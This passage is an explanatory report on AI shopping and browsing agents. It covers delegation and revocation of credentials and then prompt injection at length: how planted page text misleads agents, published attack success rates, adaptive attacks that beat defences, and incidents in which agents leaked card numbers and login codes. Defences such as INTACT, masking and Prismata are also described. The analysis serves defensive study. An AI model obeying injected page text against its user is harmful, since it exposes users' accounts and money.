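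This guarantees that authority never grows along the chain, but it doesn't force anyone to reduce it. If the shoe agent handed over T1 itself, the price agent could place orders. The code also doesn't show who added each condition, whereas South wants the service at the end of a chain to be able to verify the whole path back to the user.

*Blocking Delegation is an Anti-pattern* (Karp, 2026) rejects banning agents from passing on their authority. A shop would struggle to enforce such a ban, because the shoe agent could share its full token or relay the price agent's requests as its own. Either way, the shop would know less about who was using the account than if it had allowed a narrower token.

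Agents may also pass on limits in plain language. South and colleagues describe a project management agent, Alice, that asks an accounting agent, Bob, for financial data and explains what its user has permitted. Bob turns this explanation into a precise rule, such as read-only access to two columns of one dataset, and Alice or the user approves it. This produces a record people can inspect later. But Bob interprets the limits on its own work, so the arrangement depends on Bob's company to enforce them unless the dataset has its own controls.

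### Cancelling a permission

If the user finds shoes elsewhere and cancels the task, an OAuth authorization server can immediately stop issuing new tokens. A shop that checks every token with the server will learn of the cancellation at once. Many services save time by checking only the token's signature and expiry, so they may accept a cancelled token until it expires.

Revoking access is even harder when agents delegate to other agents. If the shop issued the original token, it can delete that grant from its records and refuse everything that agents derived from it. This becomes difficult when several companies accept a token without checking with its issuer. South calls revocation in such systems a "largely unsolved" problem because there is no clear mechanism for telling every agent and service in the chain that the user has withdrawn access.

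The OpenID Foundation is working on parts of a solution. Its Shared Signals Framework lets companies notify each other of security events, such as a cancelled permission, in close to real time. Another protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, lets an identity provider instruct a website to end a user's session. Both require the receiving company to take part, so a small shoe shop that has never connected to the system won't receive these messages.

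South also recommends limiting how often an agent can use a credential. An agent can do a lot in a few minutes, so a short lifetime alone may not prevent much harm. A token that is good for one order limits the damage even if the cancellation arrives late. One shop can easily enforce this by recording that the agent has used the token. If the token is valid at ten shops, each will count only its own orders unless they share a counter, so the agent could place ten orders.

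A compromised agent may be able to use its registration to obtain new tokens after its current ones are cancelled. South therefore treats removing the agent's identity, with all its permissions, as a separate step.

### Shops and users who have never met

OAuth generally assumes that the agent's software has registered with the shop and that the user has an account there. An agent that searches the whole web will often find the best price at a shop where neither is true.

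Software can register automatically through Dynamic Client Registration. South considers this a serious security flaw when registration is open to everyone, because it produces large numbers of clients that nobody can trace to a responsible company. A newer proposal uses a web address as the client's identifier. The shop fetches a description of the software from that address, much as it fetches a provider's keys under Web Bot Auth. The shop then knows who controls the address but still has to decide whether to trust them.

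The user faces the same uncertainty about the shop. A correctly formed delegation token does not protect the user if the agent presents it to a counterfeit store. In a test that Iqbal recounts, Comet gave a user's card details to such a store. South suggests that the agent pause and ask for approval on a trusted device before it connects to an unfamiliar service. The user would then have to judge the shop from the information in that request.

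Sometimes a site only needs to know that a real person is behind the agent, not who that person is. A forum might want to admit assistants that work for its members while excluding a thousand fake members run by one company. South and colleagues suggest combining delegation with personhood credentials, which Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed in 2024. An issuer, such as a government office, checks that each applicant is a real person and gives them only one credential. The holder can then use a zero-knowledge proof to show a website that they have a credential without revealing their name. Each website sees a different pseudonym, which stays the same on later visits. The forum can therefore ban an abusive member but can't link that member to an account elsewhere. To send an agent, the member could sign a delegation token under the forum's pseudonym.

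Such a credential proves that a person obtained it, but not that this person wants what the agent is doing. People could lend or sell their credentials, and a site can't easily detect a sale. An honest holder could still run a hundred agents, though a site can set a limit per person. The issuer also decides who qualifies, and people without acceptable documents could lose access along with their agents.

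Anonymity is of limited use when an agent buys shoes, because the shop needs an address and a payment. It matters more on sites where people read, write or ask for advice. South and colleagues mention Australia's age restriction on social media, under which platforms check users' ages and may shut out agents as a side effect. Delegation could let a platform admit an agent working for an adult whose age the platform has verified. South adds that fitting zero-knowledge proofs into existing identity standards and regulation remains a significant challenge.

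### What carries over from agents inside companies

Much of the standards work so far concerns agents that companies run on their own systems. The October 2025 OpenID paper concludes that existing OAuth methods work well when one organisation controls the agent, the user accounts and the services. These methods may fall short when an agent crosses from one organisation to another or works for long periods without its user.

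NIST began with the same easier case. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to demonstrate how companies can apply identity standards to agents. It left external agents from untrusted sources, such as a shopping agent at an unfamiliar shop, for a possible later stage. But the paper's questions for the public include some that also apply to the shop, such as how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to give it minimal access when nobody can fully predict what it will need to do.

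The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026). In comments to NIST in March, the OpenID Foundation (2026) said that people and agents expect more detailed control from identity systems than organisations have put in place.

NIST has since published guidance in stages. The August post advises companies to give each agent its own identity and short-lived, narrow credentials. In September, NIST (2026) completed guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse, including how organisations issue, verify and revoke them. *NIST and CISA finalize token security guidance for federal cloud systems* (Jadhav, 2026) describes the guidelines' audience as government agencies and cloud providers. On 27 October, Booth and three co-authors (2026) continued the series with a post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management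 Systems*. The demonstration project was still being planned when Galluzzo was due to speak about it on 10 November.

A shoe shop could adopt several of these methods unchanged, because short-lived tokens, tokens tied to a key, and records that name both user and agent don't depend on who owns the agent.

Other methods depend on an employer's control over its own systems. A company can decide which agents exist, define what "approve an invoice" means in all its software and remove an agent everywhere with one instruction. It can also use systems such as SPIFFE, which issues an identity to a program after checking the machine it runs on. South notes that this requires control over the infrastructure, and a shop has no control over an agent provider's servers or a customer's laptop. No single administrator has authority over the shop, the user and the agent provider, so they would have to agree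 on what each scope (a named permission) means and whose signatures to accept.

For consumers, NIST reports that the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early phases of exploring agent credentials bound to a user's identity. NIST also expects people to keep sharing their logins unless the secure method is easier. For now, the easier method is to let the agent use a browser that is already signed in, which requires nothing from the shop.

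## How often web pages mislead agents

Anyone who can steer a signed-in agent can use the account through it. The shoe agent's language model mostly determines whether the agent treats the review about size 42 as true and follows the link in it.

### Why a model may obey a stranger's text

Before each step, the harness combines the provider's standing instructions, the user's request, a record of earlier steps and the current page into one long text for the model. The model splits this text into tokens and calculates what should come next. Markers show where the user's message ends and the page begins, but the model has learned what they mean only from examples. Nothing in its design stops a review on the page from influencing the next click in the same way as the user's request. George Chalhoub of University College London told Fortune (2025) that prompt injection "collapses the boundary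 between the data and the instructions".

At first, researchers mainly studied users who typed text themselves to get round a chatbot's rules. Greshake and colleagues (2023), in *Not What You've Signed Up For*, introduced indirect prompt injection, in which a third party puts such text where a model will later read it. They demonstrated it on Microsoft's Bing Chat, among other systems. The victim is the user, who typed nothing unusual and may never see the text.

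Web developers face a similar problem with databases, called SQL injection. Suppose the shop lets visitors search its reviews by keyword, and a careless program pastes the keyword directly into a command in SQL, the language most databases use. A visitor who types a piece of SQL can then change the command, perhaps so that it returns other customers' addresses. Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and the database works out the command's structure before filling the blank with the visitor's text. Whatever the visitor types can then only be a value to search for, so the method also stops attacks that nobody has invented yet.

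Developers have to use parameterised queries everywhere to prevent SQL injection, and many don't. Iqbal notes that in 2025 SQL injection joined cross-site scripting, the insertion of hostile code into web pages, at the top of a widely used ranking of dangerous software weaknesses. But a developer who does use a parameterised query can be sure that query is safe from SQL injection.

A language model has no equivalent of the blank, because no separate stage fixes the meaning of the request before the page arrives. A harder obstacle is that the page is supposed to affect what the agent does. If the shop itself lists size 42 as sold out, the agent should look elsewhere, so a filter that removed all of the page's influence would leave the agent unable to shop. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that an agent has to be influenced by a tool's documentation to use the tool at all. They compare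 prompt injection to dynamic code loading, in which a running program fetches and executes further code. Programmers find this useful but have never made it entirely safe.

Even if the shoe agent could perfectly separate instructions from data, false claims could still mislead it. "Size 42 is out of stock" contains no instruction, but an agent that believes it may follow the link for sensible reasons.

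### Training a model to rank its sources

Providers train models to weigh instructions by their source. In one version, described in OpenAI's *The Instruction Hierarchy* (Wallace et al., 2024), the developer's instructions rank highest, then the user's, then text that arrives through tools, such as a web page. The training examples include conflicts between these levels, and the model learns to ignore lower-ranked instructions that contradict higher-ranked ones. It also learns to follow lower-ranked instructions that fit the task, so that it doesn't refuse every instruction it reads on a page.

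Later training has added attacks that other models generate. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, OpenAI built an automated attacker, GPT-Red, through self-play, in which a system improves by competing against a model or a copy of itself. ITPro reported that for its Atlas browser, OpenAI combined a model trained on attacks with what it called a "rapid response loop" to find and fix new weaknesses.

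Training changes how likely a model is to obey a hostile instruction, but it can't guarantee that the model won't. Christodorescu and colleagues compare this training with a protection in computer chips that marks some regions of memory so that the processor never runs their contents as code. A model trained to treat page text as data offers the same protection only with some probability, which varies with the input. They argue that if a check works 99% of the time, an attacker can look for the 1% of cases where it fails. Engineers can prove that some small conventional programs will always apply a rule, but no one can currently prove this for a model.

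### Marking and screening the page

The harness can also make the boundary clearer to the model. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* lists "spotlighting" among Microsoft's defences. Hines and colleagues (2024), who introduced the method at Microsoft, marked untrusted text, for instance by putting an unusual character between all the words, and told the model to treat text marked this way as material to read, never as instructions. In their experiments, the attack success rate fell from over 50% to under 2%.

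However, the model still reads the words and has to apply its instructions about them. The harness must also identify which text to mark. If it marks the whole shoe page, the shop's genuine delivery notice looks as doubtful as a stranger's review. If it marks only the reviews, it has to detect where they begin and end, which the next section covers.

Another approach is to screen the page with a classifier, a second model that estimates whether a text contains an attack. The harness can then remove the passage, warn the main model or stop. Microsoft's Prompt Shields does this, and Anthropic uses classifiers in its browser extension. A classifier only has to detect attacks, so it needn't take the page's advice into account, as an agent buying shoes must. But like the main model, it judges language by learned patterns, and an attacker can look for wording that gets past both. The false statement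 about size 42 may get past the classifier without any special wording, since it resembles thousands of honest reviews.

False alarms limit how strict a classifier can be. Suppose, for illustration, that one page in 10,000 is hostile, and that a classifier catches 99% of hostile pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a million pages, it would catch 99 of the 100 hostile ones but also flag 9,999 harmless ones. Only about one alarm in a hundred would be real, and users who see that many false warnings will start to ignore them. The provider can raise the threshold for flagging a page, but the classifier will then miss more attacks.

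### What the companies' tests show

AI companies publish test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempted attacks that achieve the attacker's goal. This rate doesn't measure how many hostile pages exist.

OpenAI's figures show that indirect attacks are much harder to resist than direct ones. In an August 2026 update, GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of direct attacks by GPT-Red, according to TechRepublic. When the instructions were in emails, web pages, files or other material that the model had to process, its average failure rate was 3.77%. The rates for Terra and Luna, two other models in the family, were 3.32% and 2.94%. On 7 October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct attacks and 97.13% of indirect ones, an indirect failure rate of 2.87% (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13%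 on Indirect Injection Defense*).

If OpenAI ran the same test both times, the indirect rate fell by about a quarter between the two Sol models. It remained hundreds of times the direct rate. The indirect rate is probably higher because the hostile sentence in an indirect attack comes with material the model needs for its task, so the model can't ignore the whole message. OpenAI also calls GPT-6 Astra, which it documented in September, significantly more robust to prompt injection than GPT-5.6 Sol.

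Anthropic reports separate results for coding, operating a computer through its screen, and browsing. In November 2025, it tested its browser extension against an automated attacker that tried and combined many techniques known to work. It compared the models alone, with its old safeguards, and with improved ones. PYMNTS puts the attacker's success rate at 1% and calls that a meaningful risk. The Decoder reports that no attack on browser agents using Claude Opus 5, a 2026 model, succeeded in 129 test scenarios. Anthropic says resistance to prompt injection is one of the areas where that model improved most over its predecessor, Opus 4.8.

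A result of zero in 129 is very good, but the true rate could still be above zero. People chose the scenarios, so they weren't random draws, but even with independent random draws, a true rate of 2.3% would produce no successes in 129 about one time in 20. Many attempts within each scenario would strengthen the result for those scenarios but provide little evidence about kinds of page that the set left out.

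The Decoder also reports a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan. After 15 attempts, attackers had succeeded in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for Opus 4.8. Two other Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, had rates of 2.6% and 2.8%. None of the four blocked every attack, including the model with a perfect score for browsing.

*FrontierBreach*, a benchmark from the security company PromptArmor, tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a portfolio of bonds, and checks whether an attacker can steal data or manipulate a system. PromptArmor describes it as the only known benchmark with any successful attacks on Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The lack of successful attacks on other benchmarks is a good sign for the model's security, but it may also mean that those benchmarks have become too easy. PromptArmor sells security services, so it benefits from a test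 that finds problems.

These figures cannot be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's average covers emails and code repositories as well as web pages, Anthropic's 129 scenarios cover only browsing, and each company chose its own attackers.

### What outside researchers found

Tests of finished products have produced worse results. In January and February 2026, researchers at the University of Washington examined seven browsers with built-in agents. According to Darinor's *The Same-Origin Policy Is Only as Strong as Your Browser Agent* (2026), an injection on one page could make the agent in four of them read data from another site. The same-origin policy did not prevent this because it restricts only scripts. Providers have since changed their models, so the count may not hold for current browsers.

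*AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that four research teams compromised AI agents in different ways within ten days in July. One target was Claude for Chrome. Another attack worked through an agent's memory, where a provider stores information for later tasks. An agent with memory may act on hostile text long after leaving the page, when neither the user nor a page classifier has any reason to look for it.

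Iqbal's experiments give a much higher rate than the system cards do. He inserted attacks into copies of 1,091 real web pages and counted an attack as successful as soon as the model planned the step the attacker wanted. The attacks succeeded 73.1% of the time against a conventional agent and 12.8% of the time against his own design, INTACT. The conventional agent was a research baseline without a commercial provider's classifiers, so the 73.1% figure is better evidence about the usual way of feeding pages to a model than about any product on sale.

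Volunteers were less successful against an email assistant built on Claude Opus 4.6. Willison, the programmer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes a public challenge in which people tried 6,000 times to make the assistant reveal a secret, and all of them failed. The assistant had explicit rules against revealing credentials or running commands in response to anything in an email. The volunteers also had to obtain one particular secret, whereas a criminal can accept any useful result.

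The same model did much worse when it operated a computer through its screen. VentureBeat, citing Anthropic's February 2026 system card, reported that a single attack attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, attackers had succeeded in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. A success rate measured for one combination of model, task, safeguards and number of attempts therefore can't safely be applied to another.

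### When attackers adapt to the defence

A defence can look strong because its designers tested it against old attacks. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) examined this problem in 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaks (attempts by users to get round a model's rules). The defences included training, special prompts such as spotlighting, and classifiers. The original papers reported attack success rates near zero for most of them.

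The researchers then let the attacker respond to each defence. They used automated search and human testers, revising their attempts based on what had worked, and succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The human testers were more than 500 participants in a competition, who together beat every defence they faced.

The study shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence that a defence will stop an attacker who knows how it works and has time. It doesn't show that 90% of attacks succeed against the agents people use today. The defences tested were mostly research designs and separate filters, many of them on older or smaller models, while commercial agents combine several layers of defence.

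Companies have since made their own tests more demanding. GPT-Red is an adaptive attacker, and Anthropic uses external testers and a live bug bounty, which pays outsiders for successful attacks. Such tests still cover a limited number of attempts. Gray Swan's published rates are for 15 attempts, while the Opus 4.6 figures more than quadrupled between the first attempt and the 200th. A criminal who can run the same agent may make thousands of attempts in private and then put only the successful text on a web page.

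### From one hostile page to many

A user cares less about one page than about months of browsing. Suppose each hostile page succeeds with probability p, and that the outcomes are independent. The agent resists one page with probability 1 − p, and it resists n pages with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

Cross reports an attack success rate of 2.87% per hostile page for GPT-6 Sol. At that rate, the agent resists ten hostile pages with probability 0.9713¹⁰, or about 0.747, which leaves a 25.3% chance that at least one attack succeeds. That chance passes one half at the 24th hostile page. The table applies the same formula to three of the published rates.

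| Published rate used for p | 1 hostile page | 10 | 50 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (Claude's browser extension, 2025) | 1% | 9.6% | 39.5% | 63.4% |
| 2.87% (GPT-6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 2.87% | 25.3% | 76.7% | 94.6% |
| 3.77% (GPT-5.6 Sol, indirect attacks) | 3.77% | 31.9% | 85.4% | 97.9% |

These columns cover only hostile pages, and most pages are harmless. If a share h of all pages is hostile and an attack on a hostile page succeeds with probability p, the risk per page is h × p. For example, if h is one in 10,000 (an invented figure) and p is 2.87%, an agent that opens 10,000 pages meets one hostile page on average, and the chance that an attack succeeds is about 2.8%. The risk depends as much on h as on p, but the companies measure only p.

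The formula also fails when the outcomes of attempts are linked. For Opus 4.6, p = 17.8%, so if attempts were independent, the success rate would reach about 79% by the eighth attempt and nearly 100% by the 200th. The actual rate after 200 attempts was 78.6%. Some situations were evidently easy for the attacker and others very hard, and repeated attempts on a hard one mostly failed. In an extreme case, 3% of attacks always work and the rest never do. The average success rate is then 3%, and repeating one randomly chosen attack 100 times still gives the attacker only a 3% chance of success.

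Other dependencies between attempts make the risk worse than the formula suggests. An attacker who learns from each failure raises p with every attempt. Millions of users may also rely on the same model, so a text that misleads one agent will probably mislead many others in the same week. Even if the average number of victims over a year is modest, nearly all of them could be hit at once. Once somebody notices the attack, the provider can respond with a new classifier, which may push p for that text close to zero.

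### Attacks outside the laboratory

Several attacks have worked on products already in use. Iqbal lists hidden instructions in Reddit posts and comments that led agents to leak one-time login codes and credit card numbers, and links that made them send out email and calendar data. Cross mentions EchoLeak, a weakness in the office software assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot that let an attacker extract data without any action by the user.

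These cases show that the attacks work, but they are poor evidence that criminals use them. Brave's researchers staged the theft of the login code to show that Perplexity's Comet was vulnerable, and a security company discovered EchoLeak and reported it to Microsoft. Unlike researchers, who publish their results, successful criminals have good reason to keep their attacks secret.

Iqbal also cites two reports of injections on live websites aimed at agents, so these texts aren't confined to demonstrations, but finding one doesn't show that it ever misled an agent. To estimate how common the danger is, researchers would have to scan a representative sample of pages, including reviews and advertisements that change from visit to visit, and then test which of the texts work on current agents. The estimate would soon be out of date. Agents still rarely reach a checkout, so criminals have had little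 to steal through purchases, but that will change if agents buy more.

Victims may not recognise an attack either. If a planted review leads the shoe agent to buy a worse pair, the user sees only a disappointing purchase.

### What the falling rates allow

In December 2025, OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, like scams on the web, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". The Decoder contrasted that statement with Opus 5's result of zero in 129 and suggested that Anthropic may have solved the problem for browsers. The evidence of progress is strong. Rates were in double figures for some tasks in February 2026 but had fallen to low single figures or zero in several tests published later that year. In Willison's experience, the companies' training has made attacks much harder. OpenAI's comparison with scams still holds, because better judgement reduces deception but doesn't end it.

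The progress matters most for tasks where a mistake does little harm. An agent that compares shoe prices without being signed in anywhere can at worst waste the user's time or recommend a bad shop. Attacks on hostile pages succeed 2% of the time or less, and few pages are hostile, so many people would reasonably accept that risk.

A large provider has to plan for successful attacks even if an individual user hardly needs to think about them. If a service has 10 million users whose agents each open ten pages a day, and one page in a million is hostile, those agents open 100 hostile pages daily. At the same 2.87% success rate, about three attacks succeed each day, or roughly 1,000 a year. Cutting the rate to a tenth would still leave around 100 victims a year, and attackers who profit from them would put up more pages.

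Fortune reports that OpenAI advises users to give agents specific instructions. A hostile page has a harder time misdirecting an agent told to "buy these shoes from this shop" than one told to "find me some shoes and deal with whatever comes up", although the model still has to keep to the narrower task. Willison goes further and advises against deploying an agent wherever an injection could cause irreversible damage. By that standard, a user could let the agent order the shoes from a shop that accepts returns, but should not leave it signed in to an email account that receives one-time login codes, because a stolen code can't be taken back.

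## Recording who wrote each part of a page

The harness usually passes the page to the model without recording who wrote each part, so even a well-trained model cannot reliably identify who wrote the sentence about size 42. The shop's server sends the first version of the page, including the price and the stored reviews. Scripts then change it in the browser. An advertising company's script may insert a banner, a payment company's may open a frame for card details, and an analytics company's may attach tracking code to the shop's own buttons.

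Provenance is a record of who created or changed a piece of content. It differs from integrity, which means that nobody has altered the content since a certain point, and from truth. Even if the shop can prove that a customer called Dana posted the review on 3 November and that nobody has changed it since, the review could be wrong that size 42 is out of stock. Provenance can help an agent decide whose text may lead to which action, but the agent needs other evidence, such as the shop's own size menu, to decide whether to believe Dana.

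### What the browser gets wrong

Browsers track origins, which works for content in a separate frame. But when an advertiser's script writes a banner directly into a shop's page, the browser treats the banner as the shop's. Iqbal points out that this weakens a protection in Chrome's agent, which hides frames whose origins are unrelated to the task. An advertisement that would be hidden in a frame would get past this protection if a script wrote it into the main page.

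To measure the gap, Iqbal loaded the landing pages of popular websites in September 2026 and recorded which script created or changed each element, such as a heading, link or button. On 1,270 pages, the browser's own records attributed an average of 10% of elements to third parties, compared with 22.7% in his records. Across all the pages, the browser attributed 58.7% of third-party elements to the first party. It missed about nine in ten of the third-party elements that accept typed text or submit forms.

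Iqbal's count of third-party content includes elements that the site created and a third party only changed, for instance by attaching code that responds to clicks. It also includes content from Sam's Club's own image domain, samsclubimages.com, because he identifies companies by their registered domain. Even so, 86% of the pages contained at least one element that the browser misattributed, so an agent can't safely treat the origin as the author.

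### How INTACT works

Iqbal's system, INTACT, uses the better record to limit what each piece of text can cause. It works in five steps:

1. Before the page's own scripts run, INTACT wraps the browser functions that create and change elements. When a script calls one of them, the wrapper checks which script made the call and records its source. INTACT treats an element as untrusted if it can't identify the script.
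2. It combines these records with the DOM and the accessibility tree into a representation called GENTREE. Each element's entry lists its text, who created and changed it, and what it can do. A link can open another page, for example, but an ordinary paragraph can do nothing.
3. It divides the page into chunks of about 1,500 characters, and the language model picks the chunk where it can best carry out the task.
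4. The model goes through that chunk one element at a time. It receives the user's request, the element's own markup and a short log of earlier decisions, but no text from other elements. It answers whether to click, type, select or do nothing.
5. The harness carries out the answer only if the element is capable of that action. It asks the user before acting on any third-party element.

The harness applies each of the model's answers to the element it has just shown the model, so the model never selects which element to act on. A sentence in an advertisement can therefore influence what the agent does with that sentence, but it can't make the agent click a button elsewhere.

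On the shoe page, the model selects 42 from the size menu, then clicks "Add to basket". Suppose an advertiser's script adds a sentence telling AI assistants to open a rival offer. The model may try to follow the instruction, but the sentence contains nothing to click. If the script instead adds a "Buy size 42 now" button, the model may well click it, since that looks like a sensible next step. GENTREE lists the advertiser as the button's author, so the harness stops and asks the user.

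At the checkout, the harness also asks before it types into the payment company's frame. Iqbal built an example in which a payment company added an invisible field for the names of the items in the basket. A conventional planner, which read the whole page at once, filled in the names. INTACT did not, because the call that handled the field did not include them.

The $120 limit is harder to enforce with this design. The price is in one element and "Add to basket" in another, and the planner can't compare values across elements. When the model decides whether to click the button, its input doesn't show whether the shoes cost $112 or $135, so some other check has to enforce the limit.

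### What the tests of INTACT measured

Iqbal wanted to know what happens after a model has been misled, so in his tests with planted attacks he told the model to obey any instruction it found, even against the user's wishes. This probably explains much of the difference between the attacks' 73.1% success rate against the conventional planner and the far lower rates in companies' system cards.

INTACT's planner missed 12.8% of the 1,091 attacks. Each of these would at most have led to a request for the user's consent, leaving the outcome to the user's answer. Only 8 of 545 attacks got through when the planted text told the agent to act on somebody else's element, but about 44% did when attackers put their own bait in the site's document, such as an input field with a "Continue" button.

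Users would at least see few such requests. On 979 of the 1,091 ordinary tasks, the planned steps involved no third-party element. On 58 of the other 112, the agent was answering a cookie banner or similar dialog from an outside company, and people may learn to approve requests like these without reading them.

Iqbal puts the loss of functionality at 3.7% of tasks, based on 40 tasks where a model judged only the conventional planner's choice of elements suitable. The model's judgments were inconclusive for roughly a third of the plans, and Iqbal did not carry them out to check. The model also rated 10% of INTACT's plans unsuitable, compared with 4.9% of the conventional planner's, so the actual loss may be higher. INTACT took 83 seconds to plan a typical task, compared with 2.5 seconds for the conventional planner, and cost 0.45 cents instead of 0.21. Iqbal estimates that running many of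 the calls in parallel would reduce the time to 12.5 seconds.

### Reviews that the shop stores itself

INTACT attributes content to whoever delivered it, which doesn't reliably identify who wrote a customer review. In the shoe example, the shop serves its own reviews, so GENTREE would attribute both Dana's review and the link below it to the shop, and the harness would not ask before clicking the link. If an outside review company's script supplied the same review and link, the harness would ask.

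*Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (Nikolić, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) instead defines content as untrusted if the site owner can't vouch for it, whatever its origin. The owner adds a `data-untrusted` label to the markup around reviews, for example, and the harness covers each review with a numbered placeholder before the agent sees the page.

If the agent needs information from a review, it queries a separate, quarantined model that reads the review and can return only a yes or no, a number, a date or a choice from a fixed list. For example, the agent could check whether the reviewer found the shoes narrow. Even if text in the review completely controls the quarantined model, the answer can't contain text such as "order through this link".

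On ten purpose-built websites, agents completed about as many tasks with masking as without it, at 1.05 to 1.84 times the cost. The restriction on answers caused more trouble on GitLab, where agents gave up on four of 41 types of task because those tasks needed free text, such as a contributor's name. Agents could finish them once the user was allowed to approve the text before it reached the agent.

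Nikolić and colleagues labeled GitLab, Reddit and Booking.com by hand, using only 15 to 30 rules per site. *Secure-CUA* (2026) also relies on hand-written rules for each application and treats how to obtain them as a separate problem. For sites without labels, Nikolić and colleagues have a model infer them from the page's markup. They first remove all the text so that a hostile review can't affect its own label. The model then has to rely on clues such as a section the developer named "featured-review".

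*Prismata* (Villa, Ozdarendeli and colleagues, 2026) also uses a model to infer authorship, but divides authors into the site's developer, its users, hosted parties such as marketplace sellers, and external parties such as advertisers. It starts with the outermost element and works inwards, and no element can be trusted more than the one containing it. Once the heading "Reviews" marks a region as user content, everything inside keeps that label or a less trusted one, so a reviewer can't gain the shop's authority by writing "Official notice from the shop".

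Prismata separately checks whether the task requires each button or link, taking into account the elements that enclose it. For the shoe purchase, it should disable the button that changes the account password. In tests with deceptive pop-ups, Prismata reduced the average attack success rate from 85.5% to 0.7%. Without attacks, the agent completed 26.6% of tasks with Prismata, compared with 29.9% without it.

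The three systems would treat the shoe page differently:

| Part of the page | INTACT | Masking with the shop's labels | Prismata |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price set by the shop | Shop | Trusted | Developer |
| Review stored by the shop | Shop | Untrusted, if labelled | User, if the markup gives a clue |
| Banner written into the page by an advertiser's script | Advertiser | Untrusted, if the shop labelled that area | External party, if the markup gives a clue |
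| Seller's description that the shop's own script fetches and displays | Shop | Untrusted, if labelled | Hosted party, if the markup gives a clue |

INTACT is therefore stronger on advertisements, while the other two are stronger on reviews and sellers' descriptions. An agent could combine them. Iqbal suggests extending INTACT to mark a script as untrusted once the script receives data from a third party. This would cover the seller's description, but he has not built it.

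### What one wrong label does

Masking prevents an attack completely only if every label is right. Nikolić and colleagues tested this on GitLab with 12 attacker goals, such as deleting a project. The attacks succeeded 17% of the time without a defence, 8% with a written warning to the model and 0% with correct masking. When the researchers mislabelled one element as trusted, the description field that contained the attacks, the rate rose to 6%. The uncertainty around these rates is large, but with that one mistake, masking worked only about as well as the warning.

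One masking mistake is enough to let an attack through, because the agent still plans from the whole visible page and a hostile sentence that escapes the mask can refer to any button on it. Such mistakes are likely on some sites when a model infers the labels. In tests by Nikolić and colleagues, the model found every kind of untrusted element on Reddit but missed about 7% of them on Booking.com and 10% on GitLab. About a fifth of what it masked on GitLab was trusted content, but masking trusted content only makes the agent less useful.

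Prismata limits the damage from a wrong label by letting an attacker's text affect an element's label only if the text is in that element or in one that encloses it. Villa and colleagues examined 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on 5,664 pages and found 94 that led to something an agent could click or fill in and had no earlier clue to who wrote them. Language models helped identify the untrusted content and the clues, so the count may be affected by the same kind of mistakes it is meant to measure.

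In INTACT, a wrong attribution removes the request for consent but leaves the isolation in place, so the misattributed text still can't direct the agent to another element. This isolation makes INTACT more tolerant of errors, but it also prevents the agent from comparing two prices.

### Where a record of authorship stops helping

Labelling a statement with its author does not make it true. If Dana's review falsely says that size 42 is sold out, the quarantined model can correctly tell the agent that Dana reports this, and the agent may leave a shop that has the shoes. Villa and colleagues exclude fake reviews from their defence, calling them a moderation problem that existed long before web agents. Masking does make one kind of manipulation harder. The quarantined model reads each review separately, so a review that contains "report all reviews as positive" can affect only its own rating,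 and an attacker has to plant many reviews to change the overall result.

All three systems also depend on the first party being honest. If a criminal breaks into the shop's server and changes the delivery instructions, the systems will treat the new text as the shop's own. Nikolić and colleagues suggest masking on a list of trusted domains and less certain defences elsewhere. They cite an estimate that 3,000 domains receive half of all internet traffic, so a short list could cover many visits. But the cheapest running shoes may be at a shop that isn't on the list. The list also has to exclude fake shops, because their owners control every label.

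Attacks across several pages also exploit the assumption that the site operator is honest. On the shoe page, a good label marks Dana's link as a customer's. Once the agent follows the link, Dana's own website becomes the first party, and its instructions count as those of an honest site operator. INTACT's protection covers only the page on which the agent is planning. The harness needs rules that track untrusted data through the whole task, so that it records that a stranger's link led to Dana's site.

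A screenshot does not record who wrote each part of a page. Nikolić and colleagues solve this problem by covering untrusted regions before the agent receives the screenshot, as does *Secure-CUA*. INTACT's planner and Prismata work from markup instead. Villa and colleagues think their labels could be mapped onto a screenshot, but have not done so. A planner that reads only markup can miss information that a shop shows as an image, such as a size chart.

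### Signed content credentials

Alternatively, the person or program that creates the content can sign it. C2PA, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, develops an open standard for this called Content Credentials. When a photographer takes a picture of the running shoes, the camera can record when and how it took the picture, add a hash (a short fingerprint of the image), and sign everything with its private key. An editing program can later add a signed record of its changes.

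Software that receives the picture recalculates the hash and checks the signature. The check fails if anyone has changed the image or the statements since the last signature. The software can also look for the signer on a list of trusted signers. The credential connects the content to the statements and to a signer, normally the device or program that did the work. Naming the photographer requires an optional extension.

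C2PA explains that provenance alone can't show whether content is "true, accurate or factual". A valid signature also doesn't give the signer any authority over the agent. Suppose Dana writes the review in a program that signs it. The agent can then verify that the sentence about the link is exactly what the program signed. But the sentence still comes from a stranger, and an attacker can sign a hostile instruction just as easily, so the signature gives the agent no more reason to follow the sentence than it had before.

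Credentials also work less well for text than for photographs. According to *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors*, version 2.4 of the standard has separate methods for web pages, for structured text such as source code, and for plain text. The plain-text method hides the credential in invisible characters so that it survives copying and pasting. The standard recommends this method only where no other is feasible, according to the documentation for another implementation, *c2pa_unstructured_text*.

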